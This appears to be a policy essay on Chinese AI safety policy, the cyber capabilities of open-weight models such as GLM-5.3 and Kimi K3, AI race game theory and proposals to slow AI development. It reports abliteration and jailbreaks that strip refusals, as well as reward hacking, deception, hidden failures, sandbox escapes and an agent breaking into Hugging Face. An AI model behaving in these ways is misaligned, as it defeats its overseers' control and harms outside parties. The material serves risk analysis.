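Some observers take Chinese statements about AI risk at face value, and others see them as a way to gain influence or slow American companies. Chen's September article supports both readings. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings, and notes that Chen sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. His top concern is that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and turn the public against the Party.

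He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to Chinese cybersecurity. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026), concludes that China treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a concern for humanity. Kyle Chan of Brookings reads the article as a call for Beijing to speed up its use of AI to find its own weaknesses. If Chan is right, sincere fear of American models could speed up Chinese development.

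The case for sincerity is stronger when officials are speaking to one another. The national emergency plan, which brings China little benefit abroad, listed AI security two months before Xi raised emergency response in a Politburo session. He returned to the subject at the end of his Shanghai speech, saying in the Chinese text that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. He was addressing an international audience, but the line matches the domestic documents.

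The Chinese government is probably more sincere about some AI dangers than others. It clearly fears political unrest and cyberattacks, and it has responded to both with binding rules and police work. On loss of control of AI, it has so far produced speeches, a principle and voluntary guidance. It could show that it takes this danger more seriously by requiring developers to test for it before release, even when testing delays a Chinese model. The promised AI law would be an obvious place for that requirement.

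## Checking the dangers and safeguards of Chinese models

Chinese law does not yet require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape human control, so most of the public evidence comes from foreign testers and what developers choose to publish. Anyone assessing a new Chinese model needs to know what dangerous things it can do and what prevents people from misusing it. A weak model without safeguards can do little harm, and a strong one with good safeguards may be acceptable, but a strong model that anyone can download is worrying.

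### Why safeguards weaken once the weights are public

A downloaded model lacks the developer's system-level safeguards, such as filters and account bans, and keeps only the refusals it learned in training. Users can weaken these refusals through abliteration, which finds the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

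A release is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard after somebody gets past it, or withdraw the model. The US government could suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic controlled that access. Nobody could do the same with GLM-5.3, because people keep copies on private machines and can pass them on. A licence gives the developer much less control. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but TechInformed notes that this condition does not apply to internal use, and criminals would ignore it.

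Before publishing weights, a developer has to judge what people might do with them for years afterwards. For example, a better program for running agents written in 2027 will also work with a model downloaded in 2026.

### How well Chinese models can hack

Testers have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other danger. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July, they used two main tests. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer) that is as powerful as possible. It earns partial credit for 16 kinds of progress, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any code. K3 could therefore score 32 percent without completing an exploit.

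The other test simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
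| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

These samples are small. A model that could complete 7 percent of such exploits would fail all 41 about one time in 20. One success in ten network attacks is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. TechInformed reports that the steps also get harder, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

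The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a way through. But the testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and an attacker with more money could run the model for longer. The testers ran only a few of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

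The comparison with American models needs care too, because the testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Safeguards can badly distort scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of graduate-level science on which they lowered Fable 5's score from 93 percent to 56 percent. Testing without safeguards is the right way to compare abilities, but it does not show what a criminal can get from a public American service. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal may find a model that completes only part of an attack more useful than a more capable model whose safeguards block the work.

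The reassuring part of the K3 result held for about a month. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, reporting a score of 54 percent on ExploitBench, against 78 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests the model came close to Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to restrict access to it in April. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

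Anthropic's findings about a competitor need outside support, and tests by the security firm Irregular provide some. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the best American models of April but was still well behind those of the autumn.

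Anthropic also measured how much labour the model saves. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, working from public information about two known flaws, combined them into a browser exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. Anthropic's researchers are experts, so this is better evidence that the model speeds up a skilled attacker than that it could turn a beginner into one.

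### What the models refuse to do

In CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, whether the model refused depended on the test. CAISI first gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). It never refused in a second test of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it worked as an agent for up to 300 turns. An attacker could apparently get help by not giving a reason for the request.

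This is partly a dilemma rather than carelessness. Security staff build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and their requests look much like an attacker's. American companies deal with this by checking who their customers are, but a developer can't check who is running a downloaded copy of its model.

On biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models in the test, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer counted as a failure of the safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen. CAISI also left the model's learned refusals in place, so its results on both subjects are a minimum for what a determined user could get.

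GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 published attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as the American models. This protection is likely to survive an open release better than refusals do, because it benefits the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

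GLM-5.3 seems no harder to misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. More sophisticated attackers do get past Western safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report* found, but they have to work harder.

### Whether the models stay under control

A model can be dangerous even without a malicious user. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a result that scores well while ignoring what users wanted. It does little harm in a test, but the same behavior could do serious harm in an agent with access to a company's computers.

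In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. The Straits Times adds that there was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, unlike agents at American companies. This may overstate the difference. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) had already reported in August that independent researchers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had seen agents break out of test environments, and the independent researchers' case it links to involves the Chinese model Kimi K3.

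The American incidents are well documented partly because the companies looked for them. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude reached real outside systems during hacking tests. The test builder had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then scanned its records again, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and found no other case as serious. A company that never searched could truthfully say it knew of no incidents, so the small number of known Chinese cases is weak evidence that Chinese developers contain their models better.

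### What Chinese developers promise and publish

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Far more companies signed a domestic pledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies joined in July 2025, when the commitments were revised to include closer attention to misuse "in frontier fields". These promises are easy to keep because they don't specify what test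 result should stop a release.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the same month, sets yellow and red lines for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It recommends that developers predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. One red line in biology is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and the framework names two sets of test questions for measuring this. These questions test what a model knows, which is easier to measure than whether it could guide someone through laboratory work. The framework's larger weakness is that it is voluntary.

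Chinese developers have tested for some of these dangers but have told the public little. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often untrained people could get complete attack code.

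Z.ai changed how it released its models during the summer of 2026. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no results for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

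The delay had limited safety benefits. Z.ai described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Anthropic got past it easily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use the models best at exploiting software flaws. Still, a company that has delayed a release for safety will find it harder to argue that delay is impossible.

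Leading American companies protect against misuse better than Chinese developers do, mainly because they keep their strongest models on their own servers. Their record on accidents is worse than their published policies suggest. Besides Anthropic's four cases, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese developers will probably bring up this record if Western officials ask them to adopt American practice.

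### What open weights are good for

Hugging Face says it defended itself against that attack with GLM-5.2. Open models are valuable to defenders, who can run them cheaply and without sending sensitive code to another company. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai, with the help of Z.ai's models, won a three-month contest to find holes in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies.

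A November test by another security firm, A Security, used new web applications that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five American models tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* puts DeepSeek's cost at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 for the cheapest American model, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. None of the five American models was made by Anthropic. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned target more often than the others, which a company scanning its own network would not want.

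Open weights also make a model easier to check. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions safety research that requires access to the weights, and AISI does some of this research itself.

Attackers get most of these advantages too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe worries less about any single hack than about criminals running teams of agents on private machines, where no company can see them. Low prices also let attackers try repeatedly. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten needs 22 tries to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though in a real network the failures might alert someone.

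The case for openness is strongest for models well below the frontier, whose dangerous abilities other tools already provide. Near the frontier, the case depends on the type of danger. People can patch software, so an open model that is better at finding flaws than exploiting them, as GLM-5.3 appears to be, may help defenders overall if they use it first. A new pathogen has no comparable patch, so a developer that published a model able to guide someone through making one would take a far greater risk than Z.ai took with GLM-5.3. The public evidence on Chinese models' biological abilities is also much thinner than on their hacking abilities.

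Governments can act on this difference. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes testing for specific high-risk abilities and controlling those abilities instead of restricting whole models. A developer could then publish most models freely and hold back the few whose high-risk abilities crossed a threshold.

### How long defenders have

AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, but AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few simulated networks. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks the larger gap on long attacks may mean that open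 models generalise less well. The estimate applies to the best open model rather than a typical one. On the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

AISI could not say whether open models would make the same jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 suggests that they can. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind, while Barry at Epoch AI estimated six to seven months.

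Defenders do not always get all of that time. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. That gave those organisations nearly five months, in which they found more than 10,000 flaws. Everyone else had to wait for Fable 5 in June, which left less than three months, and Fable's safeguards block some security work. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the patch and every user has to install it.

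If the pattern holds, then between March and June 2027 open models will match the hacking ability of the American models released in November 2026. The new limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation could delay this. A hospital or water company without early access to the best American models should not count on more than about three months' warning. It would do better to start looking for its own weaknesses now, using the open models already available.

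## Working out when a race makes catastrophe more likely

Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its protections. A much longer delay is acceptable to a developer only if no rival is about to overtake it, or if it would not much mind losing the race. Game theorists have built simple models of this choice. The probabilities in them are invented, but the models help identify which facts about the US and China matter.

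### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

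Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. After the leader chooses its safety level s, the laggard has two options.

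- It can stay behind. The leader wins, and the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
- It can cut corners. To overtake, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ.

The laggard stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, because any further precautions would tempt the laggard to overtake. This matches the formula in the paper.

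With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can set safety as high as 0.5 without the laggard gaining by overtaking, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. At that level, the laggard would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by overtaking. If enmity halves to 0.3 or the lead doubles to 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

### Enmity, numbers and information

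Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the risk their formulas give when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
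| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Extra teams usually do, since the best two are then likely to be closer together.

More surprisingly, teams generally take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. A capable team without this information will assume that it is probably ahead and act cautiously. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it cuts corners on safety. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which happens less often than a close contest. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions where enmity is low and capability matters little.

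*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the better performer usually but not always wins. It finds that knowing a rival's position raises the risk only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, this knowledge lowers the risk, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less.

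Their historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed that the US was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme he had treated as a low priority. But secrecy did harm in the missile race of the same years. The US Air Force believed Soviet boasts about missile production, so the US built missiles quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

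The US and China are somewhere between these cases. Benchmark scores and open weights show roughly how far behind the released Chinese models are, but outsiders know little about unreleased ones. A false headline that China has erased America's lead can therefore do harm by giving American developers a reason to cut corners that a seven-month lead would not.

### Desperate laggards and safety work that backfires

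A close race is sometimes less dangerous than an uneven one. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two countries gain knowledge over time and can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard uses the technology before understanding it, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises this work as a warning about closely matched competitors, but omits the case in which catching up reduces the risk.

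*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that a competitor who falls behind will take more risks out of desperation. Players in a game are weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and much more to lose, but the result gives some reason to doubt that China would give up if it were kept well behind.

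Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase risk. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both countries consider it too dangerous to use. Researchers then halve that chance, and one country decides that 10 percent is acceptable and starts using the technology. The safety improvement has raised the risk from zero to 10 percent. If both countries had already been using the technology, the same research would have halved the risk. The effect of a better safeguard therefore depends on whether the developer is already deploying its most dangerous models.

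### The security dilemma

In these models each side knows what the other wants, but real governments have to guess. This creates a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Two countries might both prefer to leave a dangerous technology alone, but because neither can be sure of the other, each starts a programme as a precaution and then takes the other's programme as evidence of hostile plans.

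AI can increase enmity between two governments even if neither started out hostile, because its defensive and aggressive uses look alike. A model that finds software flaws helps a country patch its own networks or attack another country's. Chip controls have a similar effect, since Beijing responds by spending more on its own chip industry, and Americans can then cite that spending as proof that China is racing.

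Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of superintelligence giving one state control of the world could set off an intense security dilemma. Investors normally wait when a project's outcome is very uncertain, but the US and China are speeding up their AI development. To explain why, Tan's *The Suicide Region* models their competition as a contest to move first.

### How well the assumptions fit the US and China

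All these models have a single prize. That would fit a race to superintelligence if the first country to get there could quickly gain a decisive military advantage, but it fits most of today's competition badly. Transformer reports that David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. That is a competition for market share, which has no finish line, and a column for the Lowy Institute finds the race metaphor unsatisfactory for the same reason. China's planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, though there could be an arms race in military AI.

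Leads in AI have not lasted long so far. Chinese models match the general ability of American ones about seven months later, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits after about four months. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict secrecy. Ord concludes that important ideas about AI would leak too, leaving rivals close behind. A lead would last only if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader advanced faster than rivals could copy it. Nobody can rule this out, and the case for racing depends heavily on it.

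How much safety slows a developer depends on the precaution. Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks, and protecting an agent against hijacking makes it more useful to customers. Ensuring that an AI much cleverer than people does what they want could take years. The formula uses the same units for the lead and the delay caused by safety work. If complete safety took 12 months longer than none, a seven-month lead would give a Δ of 0.58, and at an enmity of 0.6 the leader could maintain almost complete safety. If it took three years longer, Δ would be 0.19 and the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.32.

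Skipping safety tests would probably help Chinese developers less than it helps developers in the models, because their main shortage is compute and skipping tests frees little of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race gets safer when capability matters more than risk-taking.

The assumption that a disaster would harm everyone is right for loss of control, which could harm both countries whoever built the model. But a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely will act as if it had little to lose. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and China has mostly offered speeches and voluntary guidance. In both countries, company executives and investors also stand to gain far more from winning than most of the people who bear the risk.

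The loser of an AI race can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race in which both sides contribute to the danger and found it riskier than one in which only the winner does, because each side's own caution protects it less. Their model describes the present better, since people can misuse a Chinese open-weight model that is months behind the frontier.

Finally, the competitors are mostly companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually much closer to one another than to any Chinese developer, so in the two-team formula their small leads over each other leave less room for safety than America's lead over China. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American companies may avoid working together on safety for fear of breaking competition law. He suggests legal protection for joint testing, shared incident reports,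 and agreements to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The US government could provide that protection without China's consent.

### The case for winning the race

Those who want the US to win the race have had official support for some time. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats the race as real and expects it to intensify, but studies it rather than calling for the US to win.

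The best safety argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wanted the US to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to get safety right. This is the logic of Δ/e, since a bigger lead allows more precautions.

A larger lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses it to be safer, which a government that sees caution as defeat may not do. Trying to widen the lead can also increase enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but resentment raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader could still maintain a safety level of only 0.5.

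Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the assumptions motivating a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. A superintelligence powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage could also frighten the other into war or escape its makers' control. Rendall and colleagues made a similar case in October 2026, arguing that the US could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the AI. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before the US reaches superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated with tolerable losses.

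Supporters of racing can reply that holding back would not remove these dangers if China kept going, and that a less careful developer might then build advanced AI first. This reply is strong if China is in fact racing.

### The case for stopping it

Others accept that the competition is real and want to end it by agreement. Katzke and Futerman describe a US choice between seeking unilateral advantage and building a system of control that includes China. They note that the US could keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so an agreement would not have to end all competition. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

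The main difficulty is that a country could take the lead by secretly breaking the agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably one day let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no inspector could track. They suggest sharing safety research even without a treaty, since no country wants its rival to lose control of an AI. That is sensible, but here too, better safeguards might encourage riskier deployment.

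### The case that the race is largely a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that an AGI race between the United States and China had begun.

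The evidence from China mostly supports those who doubt that it is racing to build AGI. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in the AI Plus plan and no concerted government effort to concentrate compute. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The claim that China is racing has also been used to seek government funding. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

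Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, makes a different argument, which would hold even if China were racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes between people racing and a situation that rewards racing. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. She had argued in TIME in 2023 that the AI itself might win the race, so rushing could be a mistake even for a selfish player.

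The strongest reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a race doesn't need a government plan. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build artificial general intelligence or something beyond it, and Beijing may have avoided concentrating compute only because it has so little. A supporter of racing can reply to Grace that winning can sometimes bring real benefits. If a careful developer could keep control of a superintelligence and a careless one could not, it might be rational for the careful one to hurry, though every developer is likely to think that it is the careful one.

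Talk of a race can also help start one. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. If Beijing concluded that the US was determined to reach superintelligence first, it could pool its companies' chips in one project, keep research secret and restrict its scientists' movement. There are early signs of secrecy and travel restrictions. Some Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models closed, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. But profit could explain the closed models, and fear of arrests could explain the travel advice. Pooling chips would be much stronger evidence that China was racing, but there was no public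 sign of it in early December 2026.

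## Deciding whether the West can slow down while China continues

Chinese companies keep improving their models whether or not their government is racing, so the US could lose its lead if the West slows down. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

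This argument is strong because it needs few assumptions. If American developers lead by seven months, they can delay for safety by at most seven months before losing that lead. After that, the most capable models would come from Chinese companies, which publish less about their safety tests and answer to an authoritarian government. The US would have given up its lead without making the most dangerous models any safer.

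David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gives a similar estimate of the US lead. On 8 June 2026 he said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Amodei would use the lead to make time for safety work, while Sacks doesn't want the US to give up any of it. Both reason as though Chinese developers would keep up their present pace whatever American companies did, which is doubtful.

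### China as an argument against regulation

Sacks was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would vet models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. The same argument is also made against much weaker rules. In *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, Wang and Bequelin observe that almost every serious proposal in Washington to limit AI companies meets the objection that it would help China.

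The proposals would slow AI development by very different amounts. According to Astral Codex Ten, most safety advocates in the US have asked that large developers be required to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could. The blog estimates that these requirements would slow development by at most 2 percent, or about a week per year. Sacks's objection is stronger against the regulator he had in mind, since a slow approval process could hold up a model for months.

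A month before, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks had said the real issue was that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, not what American companies did. He was right about the Chinese models, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August. But what American companies did was an issue too, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same summer. Faster American development also does little to limit Chinese hacking abilities, as it gives Chinese developers better models to copy.

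If every month of the West's lead over China matters, so do the months lost through chip sales. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in office.

Wang and Bequelin reply that oversight can help American companies compete, because hospitals and police forces will adopt AI sooner if they can trust it and get redress when something goes wrong. This is a good argument about selling AI, but customers' trust won't decide who builds the most capable model.

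### Two ways to slow down

In December 2026 an analyst writing for ChinaTalk concluded that the US could slow down AI development on its own and probably stay ahead of China. Others had studied how the US might slow down, or how much distillation helps China, but nobody had combined the two to work out how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The analyst examined two ways the US could slow down.

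The first is to limit what goes into development. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. Another option is to let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research. The more AI was speeding up research, the more this would slow progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

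The second way is to keep developing models but release them later, after more testing. Elon Musk doubts that research will slow down but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delayed release gives defenders more time and keeps strong models away from criminals for longer. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release.

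Either approach needs more than one willing company. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would have to agree on what counts as paced development and let someone check that they were following the agreement. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to their coordination and stop any company from defecting. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused, the risk would remain almost as high.

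### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

The sums that follow are illustrative. They show which assumptions matter, and they are not forecasts.

Amodei's limit leaves out the effect of an American slowdown on China. Suppose the US leads by L months, and each month of American delay also delays Chinese developers by a fraction s of a month. The US can then be delayed by L / (1 − s) months before China catches up. With a seven-month lead, that limit is seven months if American delays don't slow China (s = 0) and 14 months if each one delays China half as long (s = 0.5).

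AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. Those figures imply an s between one-third and two-thirds. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that were exactly right, s would be 1 and the US could not lose its lead by slowing down.

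#### Limits on compute

The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much compute provides a 13-month lead, and that distillation removes half of it. Sixteen is four doublings, so each time American companies halve the compute they use for development, they lose a quarter of the 13 months, or 3.25 months. If distillation continues to remove half of the lead from compute, the net loss is about 1.6 months per halving.

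The table uses the earlier formula for the lead that compute provides and halves the result to allow for distillation. All leads are in months.

| Assumption | No slowdown | American compute halved | American compute quartered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 16 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Ratio of 9 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Ratio of 16, then Chinese compute doubles relative to American | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of 16, and AI doubles the speed of progress in both countries | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

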